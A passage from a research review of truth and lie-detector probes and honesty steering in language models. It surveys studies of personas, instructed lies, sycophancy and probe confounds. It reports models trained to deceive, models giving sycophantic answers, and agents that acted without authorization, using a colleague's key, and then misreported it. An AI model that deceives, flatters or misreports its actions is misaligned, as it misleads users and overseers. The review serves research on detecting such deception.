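That leaves the assistant's commitment to the topic as the most likely explanation, though the position where the probe reads could also contribute. Slocum and colleagues put false facts in a prompt and found that truth probes scored them as true more strongly in one-letter multiple-choice answers than in conversational sentences. When the probe reads a "Yes" or "No", it may partly measure whether the word matches the answer the model expects to give, which after the chakra conversation would be the role's answer. Training on opposite day should reduce this problem, but only for the kind of mismatch in the training data.

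A probe might also respond to whether an answer has settled. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, fitted a probe to first answers and kept it fixed as the conversation continued. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the correct one, so it couldn't have been tracking truth alone. The pattern did not hold on new questions in four of the other models, and Gemma wasn't among the models Tran describes, so this is only a possible explanation for the chakra result.

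When a question uses the word "you", a role can change whom the question is about. A system prompt that says "You are Charles Darwin" makes "Are you a language model?" ambiguous, and some of the consciousness questions may be ambiguous in the same way. General questions about chakras don't have this problem, so their reversal is more striking.

Researchers could decide between these explanations by testing Gemma with one refitted probe and one set of false claims about chakras. They would assign the role by system prompt in one condition and build it up through conversation in another, then score every claim as a user's statement, as an assistant's sentence and as a yes-or-no answer. If the system prompt also reversed the yes-or-no readings but not the others, the readout position would be responsible. If only the conversation produced a reversal, and did so in all three forms, the cause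 would be how the role developed. A third condition, with an equally long conversation in character but no claims about chakras, would separate the effect of length from that of commitment.

### A role or a local change of belief

Lampinen and colleagues favor the view that Gemma's representations adapt to the role it is playing, without a more fundamental change in what it knows or believes. Their best evidence is the argument between two copies, where the readout flipped depending on which copy was speaking. The weak effect of stories also fits this view, because the assistant telling a story plays an author, not someone who believes the claims. The similarity between replayed and self-written conversations fits too, because text Gemma didn't write can still give it a role.

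But quick changes don't rule out belief, because any belief a model acquires during a conversation depends on the context and could disappear when the context changes. Gemma's answers and readout reversed together, only on the topic of the conversation, and at every layer where the researchers could reliably read factuality, which suggests a real but local change. The incomplete recovery after the evaluation message also slightly supports this, because a model that had only dropped the role should have returned to its original readings. Lampinen and colleagues would describe the critic as one more role.

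The role-play reading still seems more likely, mainly because of the argument script and the reversed steering. But it could be right even if the original judgement about chakras doesn't survive anywhere in the activations, and the experiments don't show whether that judgement survives. Researchers could find out by fitting a single probe to chakra questions from both before and after the conversation, as Jayabahu did with ally and rival trials, and testing it on new questions. If the correct answer was still readable, they would also need to check whether Gemma uses it, for example when a user asks for medical advice that depends on whether chakras exist.

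## What truth probes track when truth and instructions conflict

In most training data for truth probes, the true answer is also the one the model is most likely to give and the one that follows the prompt. A probe that detects likelihood or obedience would therefore do as well on these data as one that detects truth. These probes can be distinguished only with prompts that separate the three properties, such as instructions to lie or to play someone with false beliefs.

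### Truth, likelihood and obedience

The table takes one question, "Does oxygen have the symbol O?", and puts both answers after each of two system prompts.

| System prompt | Answer | Truth | Likelihood | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "Yes" | True | Likely | Obeys |
| Ordinary | "No" | False | Unlikely | Disobeys |
| "Always answer with No" | "Yes" | True | Unlikely | Disobeys |
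| "Always answer with No" | "No" | False | Likely | Obeys |

With only the ordinary prompt, the last three columns agree, so a probe could be tracking truth, likelihood or obedience. On all four rows, labeled by truth, a probe that relies on likelihood or obedience gets half the answers wrong. Likelihood and obedience still agree in every row, so separating them requires other examples.

Jayabahu calls complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing". In the game where a model reports an access flag truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, the true value and the required answer are the same on every ally trial. Training a probe on those trials to predict one is therefore the same as training it to predict the other. On rival trials the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the true value and the required answer must add up to one. After reinforcement learning had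 taught Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals, a last-layer probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC on rival trials of 0.006 for the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for the truth.

A model's opinion of an answer also usually matches the truth. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models maths and film questions, then asked each model whether it believed its answer was correct. Sometimes a model endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Lu computed a direction from right and wrong answers in one subject and tested it on these conflicting cases in the other. In all eight comparisons, the direction followed the model's opinion instead of the facts. Such a direction may help researchers find out what a model believes, but the result shows that a probe can transfer to a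 new subject without tracking truth.

### Probes that find a character's opinion

An early demonstration of the problem came from probes trained without labels. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues examined contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues. The probe gives a probability p⁺ to the version of a question answered "Yes" and p⁻ to the version answered "No", and training makes this quantity small:

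[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when either probability is zero. A probe can meet both conditions by detecting any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether they contain a certain word. If it assigns p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions with the word, and the reverse to the others, both terms are zero for every question. This probe therefore satisfies the method as well as a perfect truth detector does.

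The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so the researchers tested whether it does. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts. In Chinchilla-70B, unsupervised probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes detected the random word perfectly. Next, the researchers inserted a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion of the review from a character named Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

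The prompt also said that Alice was an expert and that everyone copied her answers, which made her opinion the expected answer. In an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probe may not represent Alice's opinion, since it could just detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer.

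A subtler version didn't state Alice's opinion. She answered example questions correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave her wrong answer for companies while classifying other topics well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) failed to reproduce this result in Mistral-7B, where most such probes stayed accurate. So the evidence that probes pick up unstated opinions is weaker than the evidence that they pick up stated ones.

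Logistic probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments. But Alice's stated opinions were random, so the probes could learn from the labels which property to ignore. Labels don't help with this when the character's opinions match the facts in every training example.

### Fifteen personas with false beliefs

Von Klinski and colleagues tested what labeled probes do when a persona contradicts the facts. They defined a lie relative to the model's default belief, which they checked by sampling five answers to each question from the ordinary assistant. They kept only questions the assistant answered correctly, so a false answer in character couldn't come from a lack of knowledge.

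Of the 15 personas, five are from the present day (such as an astrologer), five are from fiction (such as a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*) and five are from history (such as a Ptolemaic astronomer). The system prompts could describe the character, but not the character's beliefs about the test questions or how to answer them. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions in a short sentence, once in character and once as the assistant, for a total of 8,916 answers.

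In this form, the system prompt reveals the label, because every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. For example, after "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", the model reads either the answer it gave as an assistant, that the 1969 Moon landing was real, or the answer it gave in character, that the government faked it. The true answer is now out of character and unlikely, so a probe that tracks obedience or likelihood should fail.

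Three further tests isolate one property each, and in all of them the false answer has the property:

- Likelihood: the model plays the game in which false answers earn points, and after many rounds it gives nearly all the probability to the false answer.
- Persona belief: the system prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
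- Compliance: the prompt demands a number in square brackets. The right answer to 7 + 6 comes in the wrong format, as (13), and a wrong answer comes in the right format, as [11].

A probe that follows the property instead of the truth would score near 0 on its test.

### Which probes failed

The researchers compared eight earlier probes, a chat-adapted version of one of them, and a new probe of their own. All ten are linear, so they differ mainly in their training data. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

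| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Plain statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest or untruthful instruction, main direction of difference | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
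| Honest or dishonest instruction, logistic probe | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| DolusChat, replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
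| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

The logistic probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions lost all its accuracy when both answers followed the persona prompt, which is unsurprising given its training. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that this kind of probe learns to predict which of two system prompts came before the same factual statement. Researchers leave out the statement's last five tokens so that the probe can't use the truth of the finished sentence. Such a probe should detect a prompt that encourages deception, but it has little basis for telling true answers from false ones when both follow the same prompt.

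The "Did you lie?" probe's results are harder to explain. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained it on models instructed to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down. On Gemma 4 it scored 1.000 when each answer followed its own prompt and at least 0.99 on all three property tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds remain. One possible explanation is that a conspiracy theorist who has just confirmed the Moon landing would, in character, regard that answer as the lie. But Nora's private belief didn't affect the probe's readings, so a character's belief alone isn't enough to make it fail.

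Eight of the nine older probes scored below chance on the compliance test in Llama, compared with seven in Gemma 3 and four in Gemma 4. Other results varied even more between models. The probe trained on plain statements in chat format scored 0.79 on the Nora test in Llama, 0.00 in Gemma 3 and 1.00 in Gemma 4. We would expect this if the training data are consistent with more than one property and the one the probe learns depends on the model's activations.

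The property tests are also poor predictors of which probes fail on personas. The DolusChat probe had the lowest compliance score on Llama and the best result of the older probes under a shared persona prompt. It also did well on the Gemma models, scoring 0.934 and 0.955. But *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that DolusChat detectors mostly catch lies that models were instructed to tell. The detectors scored 0.90–1.00 on a paired version of AUROC for those lies and 0.53–0.72 for lies told without an instruction, though the lies they missed were subtle.

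Inserting answers that the model wouldn't have written under a given prompt doesn't explain the failures. The ten probes averaged 0.80 when von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, compared with 0.68 after the persona prompt.

### A probe trained on disobedient answers

The new probe's training data include affirmative and negated statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, placed in the assistant's turn. They also include questions like the one about oxygen, with an instruction to answer wrongly. The replies to these questions include both "Yes" and "No", labelled only by whether they are true. The models gave the false answer more than 99% of the probability, so training penalises a probe that relies on how likely a reply is or whether it follows the instruction. The probe reads the marker that ends the assistant's turn.

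The new probe scored at least 0.900 on the persona answers in all three models. Its perfect compliance score on Llama is impressive because its training examples concerned which word to say, while the test concerned which brackets to use. But the training data explain less of its success with personas than von Klinski and colleagues' emphasis on confounds suggests. On Llama, reading the plain-statement probe at the end-of-turn marker instead of the last word raised its score under the shared persona prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. Adding the disobedient answers to the chat-format probe's training data produced a smaller gain, from 0.885 to 0.975. The evidence that the new data help is stronger in Gemma 4, where the chat-format probe scored only 0.215 and the new probe scored 0.988.

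The persona answers also have a confound that the researchers didn't remove. The assistant wrote all the true answers and the persona wrote all the false ones, so a probe could do well by recognising the assistant's way of speaking. This can't explain the arithmetic results, where both answers have the same wording, but it could inflate the persona scores. It may also affect the lower scores for some fictional characters in ways that are hard to predict. On Llama, the probe scored 0.89 for both a wizard from Harry Potter's world and a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation, compared with an average of 0.98. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models have read so much about these worlds that facts about them have become entangled with facts about the real one.

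These results bear on Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that persona prompts barely change a model's truth readout. They trained their probes on plain statements and acknowledge that the probes may track coherence or likelihood. A similar probe on the same Llama model separated the persona answers only weakly. Sturgeon and colleagues used other layers and mostly put the statements in the user's turn, so their probes may not have the same weakness. Even so, a small change in such a probe's score doesn't reliably indicate a small change in belief.

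### When a true statement counts as a lie

Ying and colleagues also pooled training data from situations where truth and instructions conflict, but they used the opposite labels. They began with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. The researchers then added two kinds of lying.

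In one test, Ying and colleagues put Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Because the user then expects falsehoods, they counted a true statement as the lie. Scored this way, probes trained on ordinary truths did little better than chance.

Transfer in the opposite direction, from the dishonest-person statements to ordinary truths, gives an AUROC of about 0.28. The literal truth of a statement seems to have kept its sign between the two prompts, at least partly, even though the low AUROC looks like a reversal. If training taught the probe to score false statements higher, then it mostly continued to do so when the prompt was ordinary. The same direction would score 0.72 if the labels followed the facts.

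Ying and colleagues train one probe on all the datasets together and take its success as evidence of a general truth direction. But to fit their labels, the probe has to score true statements higher after an ordinary prompt and false ones higher after the dishonest-person prompt. It therefore measures whether a statement's truth value fits the prompt. If the truth signal is split into an invariant component s and a component r whose sign depends on the instruction, fitting these labels requires r, while fitting von Klinski and colleagues' labels requires s.

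Both pooled probes worked on Llama 3.3 70B, so linear probes can evidently read both literal truth and expected truth from the same model. But Ying and colleagues averaged activations over the assistant's words at layer 33, while von Klinski and colleagues used activations from the end-of-turn marker at layer 20. Training one probe with each set of labels on the same activations would be a simple check.

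### Sycophantic answers

The model itself produced the other kind of lie. Ying and colleagues asked it science and maths questions, then asked again after a user whose biography listed impressive credentials gave an answer. They counted a reply as a sycophantic lie if the model dropped its original answer and agreed with the user. The controls used the same questions and biographies, but the user favored the model's original answer.

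Probes trained on ordinary truths barely detected these lies, and training a probe on the lies produced one that failed on ordinary truths. The model changed its answer on only 8.5% of questions, and more often when it had been less confident. Some of these changes may therefore reflect real changes in belief, prompted by what looks like expert testimony, and a probe that reads belief should not detect those answers as lies.

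Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to increase the difference. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, but only 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly during training. Ying and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though they didn't test whether the change causes the behavior.

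### Weighting the cosine

Ying and colleagues' weighted cosine, which predicted transfer between datasets much better than plain cosine similarity, is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

where a and b are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance of the test data, which records how much the activations vary along each direction.

For example, suppose two probes have the directions a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes will then rank most statements in a similar order, because they differ only in the second dimension, where the statements hardly vary.

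Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of the weighted version's success to future work, but much of it follows from the formula. If b is the best linear classifier for the test data, Σb points along the difference between the average true and average false activations in that data. The numerator is then proportional to the gap between probe a's average scores for true and false statements, and √(aᵀΣa) is the spread of those scores. The weighted cosine therefore comes close to measuring probe a's performance directly. But computing it requires b, a probe trained on labeled examples from the new dataset, so researchers can't use it to predict whether probe a will fail on a kind of lie they haven't yet collected.

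### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues then looked for directions that work on many datasets and directions that work on only one. They trained a probe on all the datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset. The next four, all perpendicular to it and to each other, also did well on every dataset. After removing these and the directions that several datasets shared, they still found directions that performed well on one dataset and at about chance on most others.

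In a second experiment, the researchers erased all the information a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but some no longer transferred to particular datasets. Some of the kinds, but not all, must therefore have shared the erased information. When the researchers fitted a simple model of overlapping subspaces to these results, it assigned the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six kinds of data.

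To test whether such directions affect output, Ying and colleagues ran a steering experiment in which they shifted activations along them at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer to a factual question minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent to raising the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5% and lowering it by about 7%.

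The effective specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. One explanation is that questions of fact suit directions learned from factual data, while the general direction also had to fit sycophantic answers. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more damage, which supports this explanation. Ying and colleagues propose that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones, which a probe can use even if the model never does.

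### Probes in persona coordinates

Mahadik and Skapars tried to remove irrelevant properties by limiting what a probe can read. They found the main directions along which deceptive and honest characters differ in Llama-3.2-3B, then trained probes only on each new response's position along three of those directions. They did the same with sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer and a yes-man, and their blunt opposites.

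On five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, these probes usually transferred better than probes trained on the full activations. The gains were largest where the full-activation probes had transferred worst, but these probes sometimes did worse on new examples from the training dataset. This pattern makes sense if the three coordinates leave out details that help on only one dataset. Directions built from both deceptive and sycophantic characters also improved many transfers between the two behaviors.

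The models were small (3 and 8 billion parameters), and some test sets had only 22 to 40 examples. The labels also mark deceptive and sycophantic behavior, and the questions used to build the deception directions were about leaving out information, which someone can do without saying anything false. No test compared true and false answers given after the same persona prompt. Coordinates that describe the speaker might do badly on such a test, because the role would be the same and only the claim would differ.

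### What a pooled probe can establish

High accuracy under a single deceptive prompt is weak evidence of an invariant truth signal. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, report an AUROC of 0.98 for a truth direction in Gemma-2-9B under deceptive instructions, but they fitted the direction under those same instructions. A probe that works under both honest and conflicting prompts, with labels that always follow the facts, is stronger evidence. It shows that some linear combination of the activations at that layer and token scores true answers higher than false ones under both prompts. The truth directions under the two prompts therefore can't be exact opposites, and the conflicting prompt can't have erased the difference between true and false there.

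As the algebra showed, such a probe doesn't identify a separate variable for truth. Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular directions that each worked on every dataset, so a successful probe may be one of many.

What a probe detects also depends on which token it reads. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe reads the end of a finished answer, after the model has processed a sentence saying that the Moon landing was real or fake. It can detect whether that sentence is true even if nothing at the last token before the answer distinguished true from false. Some pooled probes do detect information that isn't in the visible text. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained one on 28 families of data, and it could distinguish one model's lying denials of a hidden goal from another model's honest denials in the same words. But that probe is a small transformer, so its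 success isn't evidence of a single truth direction.

Jayabahu tested whether a pooled probe merely reads a copy of the prompt by changing the game so that the model had to work out the flag's value by comparing two quantities. In Gemma-2-9B, a pooled probe could read a stated value by layer 4, but for a computed value it stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000. The delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. However, the direction learned from stated values didn't carry over to computed ones. When pooled probes trained on stated values were applied unchanged to computed values in the reward-trained model, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282. New pooled probes trained on the computed values reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the truth was readable on rival trials in both tasks.

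The model also may not use what the probe reads. At the layers and strengths Jayabahu tried, adding the pooled direction to the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

Von Klinski and colleagues' probe provides the best evidence for a more general signal. It was trained on one kind of conflict, an instruction to give the wrong word, and then worked on personas, Nora's belief, bracket formats and the points game. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe on a similar conflict, opposite day, and it still reversed after the conversation about chakras. Von Klinski and colleagues tested personas only in single exchanges, so we don't know whether their probe would also reverse when a role develops over a long conversation.

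## Steering toward honesty against an instruction to lie

Jayabahu's pooled probe read the true value of the access flag almost perfectly, but adding its direction to the activations left nearly all of Gemma's answers to rivals false. Other directions do make models tell the truth after an instruction to lie. How much we can learn from this about the model's beliefs depends on how researchers made the direction and what they compared it with.

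### Making a steering direction

In 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues made Alpaca more truthful by steering it along directions that separated true answers from false ones. That year, *Representation Engineering*, by Zou, Phan and colleagues, applied steering to a wider range of safety-relevant behaviors. Later studies of lying mostly compare honest runs with dishonest ones. *Can LLMs Lie?*, for example, pairs a request for a description of France's capital that calls it Berlin with a request for a factual description.

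Researchers turn such pairs into a direction in several ways. Luikham subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, train a logistic classifier on the two groups and use its weights as the direction. *Can LLMs Lie?* subtracts within each of 200 pairs and takes the first principal component of the differences, the line along which they vary most. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the researchers also checked which end corresponded to lying. They kept layers 10 to 15, where all 200 differences pointed the same way along the line.

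The earlier equation for an instruction to lie shows how an honesty direction differs from a truth direction. With the constant shift included, it is

x = m + τs + τcr + cd

where τ and c are again the signs for the statement's truth and the prompt's honesty, and s and r are the invariant and instruction-signed components. The new vector, d, is the constant shift. Before the model answers, the average over equal numbers of true and false statements is m + d under honesty and m − d under lying, because the terms with τ cancel. The honesty direction is the difference, 2d, and it contains neither s nor r. A truth direction subtracts false statements from true ones, which gives 2(s + r) under the honest prompt alone and 2s over both prompts together, so d drops out.

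Averaging over the words of finished answers gives a different result, because τ then describes the answer. Honest answers are true and average m + s + r + d, while lies are false and average m − s + r − d. The difference is 2s + 2d, which mixes the truth of the words with the instruction behind them.

Adding a truth direction makes every statement look truer, including the claim that Antananarivo is a country. To repair beliefs that a prompt had changed, researchers would have to add the direction for true statements and subtract it for false ones, so they would already need to know which statements were true. An honesty direction acts on the model's response to the instruction. On the answer-variable account, it should stop the model from converting a fact into a false answer and leave the fact unchanged. But if researchers add it before the instruction has taken effect, it could also prevent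 a change of belief or a rotation of the truth direction, so successful steering is compatible with all three accounts.

### Strength and controls

For an activation h and a direction v, the basic edit is

h′ = h + αv

How far a steering strength α moves an activation depends on the length of v. Herbster and colleagues set that length to the distance between the average honest and average dishonest activations, so α = 1 moves an activation by that distance. Their best setting for Llama-3.3-70B was α = 4.

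An edit this large could stop a lie just by disturbing the computation. Researchers therefore compare it with a random direction of the same length, which should have little effect if the chosen direction matters. They also need to check that the steered text makes sense. *Rift* (2026) describes adding a deception direction to honest runs and counting a lie whenever the right word disappeared from the answer. By this measure, the model lied in 8 of 8 cases. But its answers had become incoherent, and it wasn't lying when it wrote "Harmony" in place of Mercury or "Snowfall" in place of Everest.

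Finally, researchers test the steered model on ordinary questions, usually from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. If it does worse than it did before steering, the steering has impaired more than its ability to lie.

### Reducing instructed lies in an 8B model

*Can LLMs Lie?* added its honesty direction to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 10 to 15. When the prompt told the model to lie, the share of honest answers rose from 20% to 60% at a steering strength of 1, and fell to 0% when the researchers reversed the direction. MMLU accuracy fell only from 61.3% to 59.7%. The remaining 40% of answers may not all be lies, since the paper notes that steered models may refuse to answer or produce gibberish.

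These are also the layers where the instruction to lie reaches the formatting tokens and the result reaches the last token, so steering may keep the instruction from combining with the question. When the researchers steered layers 10 to 14, the activations ended up between the lie and truthful groups, then continued toward the truthful group in later layers without further steering. We would expect this if weakening the instruction let the model's usual processing take over.

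The same paper also describes directions for particular kinds of lie. Under a system prompt asking for malicious lies, steering the model away from such lies reduced their rate from 56% to 5%. But this direction ran from malicious lies to white lies, so a lower rate of malicious lies doesn't mean the model became more honest. In one example, when asked to comment on a slightly burnt cake that tasted bad, the model insulted the baker without steering and called the cake "divine" with it.

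The researchers also steered a model selling a bicycle helmet known to cause severe allergic reactions in over 5% of users. In their example, the unsteered model first reassured a customer with sensitive skin, while the steered one disclosed the risk in its first substantive reply. A judge model scored the unsteered model's honesty at 4 out of 10 and the steered model's at 7. But the steered model still invented details, naming plastics that the product description didn't mention.

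### Instructed and uninstructed deception

Luikham includes the random directions that the helmet and cake experiments lack. Each system prompt for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct states a fact, and the user then asks about it. In one example, a delivery vehicle needed remote help to finish its trip, and the user asks whether it completed the delivery by itself. Some prompts instruct the model to deceive by fabrication (saying something false) or omission (leaving out relevant facts). Others only give the model a reason to deceive, such as the fines a factory faces if a safety log mentions an injury.

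The table gives the average deception score from a judge model, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the coherence score in brackets. Luikham took these directions from the last token of the prompt and subtracted them at every token in layers 19 to 32. The last column gives the range over six random directions at strength −1.

| Lie | Source of direction | Unsteered | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | Random, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
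| Instructed fabrication | Instructed | 91.0 (90) | 66.5 (90) | 6.9 (94) | 6.1 (93) | 82.7–92.3 |
| Instructed fabrication | Uninstructed | 91.0 (90) | 77.3 (90) | 37.8 (92) | 43.0 (91) | 82.7–92.3 |
| Instructed omission | Instructed | 79.9 (91) | 67.6 (91) | 14.3 (93) | 20.3 (92) | 79.3–81.0 |
| Instructed omission | Uninstructed | 79.9 (91) | 78.2 (91) | 40.2 (91) | 23.4 (96) | 79.3–81.0 |
| Uninstructed fabrication | Instructed | 6.2 (100) | 1.0 (100) | 1.3 (100) | 3.7 (100) | 4.1–10.5 |
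| Uninstructed fabrication | Uninstructed | 6.2 (100) | 1.4 (100) | 3.6 (100) | 9.1 (100) | 4.1–10.5 |
| Uninstructed omission | Instructed | 49.7 (100) | 25.6 (99) | 17.4 (99) | 14.2 (97) | 44.7–59.9 |
| Uninstructed omission | Uninstructed | 49.7 (100) | 25.8 (100) | 14.0 (100) | 23.3 (99) | 44.7–59.9 |

The drop from 91.0 to 6.9 is far too large for a random disturbance to explain, and the text stayed coherent. Directions from instructed deception usually worked better than the others, even on uninstructed lies. Adding these directions had the opposite effect. At full strength, the instructed fabrication direction raised the fabrication score on uninstructed prompts from 6.2 to 84.8, while no random direction raised it above 7.3.

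The model rarely fabricated without an instruction, so Luikham separately examined the scenarios where it had. Steering with the instructed direction made it honest in 97% of them (consistent with 28 of 29), and steering with the uninstructed direction did so in 86% (consistent with 25 of 29). Random directions made it honest in 35% on average, so steering in almost any direction could remove about a third of these lies.

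The random directions are a weaker control than they look, because vectors of equal length don't disturb a model equally. Luikham measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. Perplexity was 4.81 without steering, about 5.2 with random directions at strength −1, and between 7.3 and 8.5 with the directions in the table. Activations vary along relatively few dimensions, so a random vector probably falls mostly along dimensions that have little effect on later layers. A stricter test would use an unrelated direction that raised perplexity as much as the directions in the table did.

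Directions taken from response tokens damaged the text more, with perplexities from 14 to 65 at the same strength. One of them raised the score for instructed omission from 79.9 to 95.2, but coherence fell to 48, and garbled text will leave out the facts anyway. The directions in the table come from the last prompt token, where a probe could barely detect uninstructed deception. This is consistent with the algebra, in which a prompt-derived direction isolates the instruction and a response-derived one combines it with the truth of the words. But this is only a partial explanation, because the uninstructed prompts contain no instruction to isolate.

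### Honesty steering on MASK

Herbster and colleagues made their honesty direction from 50 scenarios. In each one, the model has a role and has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the person affected asks about it. Each scenario has two prompts that differ only in their last line, which tells the model either to be truthful about the mistake or to evade the question.

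They compared three ways of adding the direction. The fixed method adds the same vector to every token. The other two first measure the token's position along the direction,

ρ = h · v̂

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and leave the token alone if ρ is above the classifier's boundary, b. Otherwise, the target method moves it to a set point on the honest side:

h′ = h + (t − ρ)v̂

with t the target position. The mirror method moves it across the boundary in proportion to its distance from it:

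h′ = h + 2α(b − ρ)v̂

so that α = 1 is an exact reflection. The target that worked best for Llama was 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation describes whole-response averages, which vary less than single tokens. It's still far outside the range of normal honest responses.

The next table gives honesty scores out of 100 on 112 new scenarios with the dishonest prompt. Without steering, Llama-3.3-70B scored 24 and Qwen3.6-27B scored 31. With the honest prompt, they scored 93 and 94.

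| Model | Method | Steering every token | Steering the response only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Fixed | 75 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Target | 77 | 42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mirror | 62 | 42 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed | 80 | 45 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Target | 66 | 47 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Mirror | 54 | 39 |

Steering also helped on MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure with the model's belief, which is established separately. Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method, 77.1% with the fixed method and 75.5% with the mirror method. The gains were largest on questions about facts that the model already knew or the prompt provided, and smaller on questions about statistics.

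The target method achieved the best MASK score but lowered MMLU accuracy from 82.2% to 65.8%, because it unnecessarily edited many ordinary tokens that fell on the "dishonest" side of the boundary. The mirror method lowered accuracy only to 78.9%, so it seems the better choice despite its slightly lower MASK score.

This damage also makes another result harder to interpret. Herbster and colleagues had models play *Among Us*, a game in which impostors deceive the other players, and steered only the impostors. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues attribute the increase to honesty because they say neither method measurably reduces capability. But the target method does reduce this model's capability, so some of the impostors' losses may be due to worse play.

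They also steered a version of Llama fine-tuned on risky financial advice, using the direction from the original model. MASK honesty rose from 46.2% to 79.4%, so the original direction still works. They conclude that the fine-tuning hadn't rotated the honesty direction, but this is too strong, because the original direction could still work after a considerable rotation.

### Why a good detector can fail to steer

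In *Rift*, the deception direction separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but subtracting it from lying runs restored the truth in 0 of 8 cases. This is a small sample, and steering can also fail because of poor settings. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) warns against treating its own steering result as proof that a direction has no causal role, and suggests trying fewer layers and smaller steps.

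In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) studied agents that acted without authorization and then misreported it. One agent deployed software with a colleague's key, then asked for permission and reported that the deployment couldn't go ahead. A linear readout could predict such false reports before the agent wrote them. Steering the model Muse-Glimmer-30B against the readout's direction didn't reduce false reports, and at the greatest strength their rate rose from 73% to 84%.

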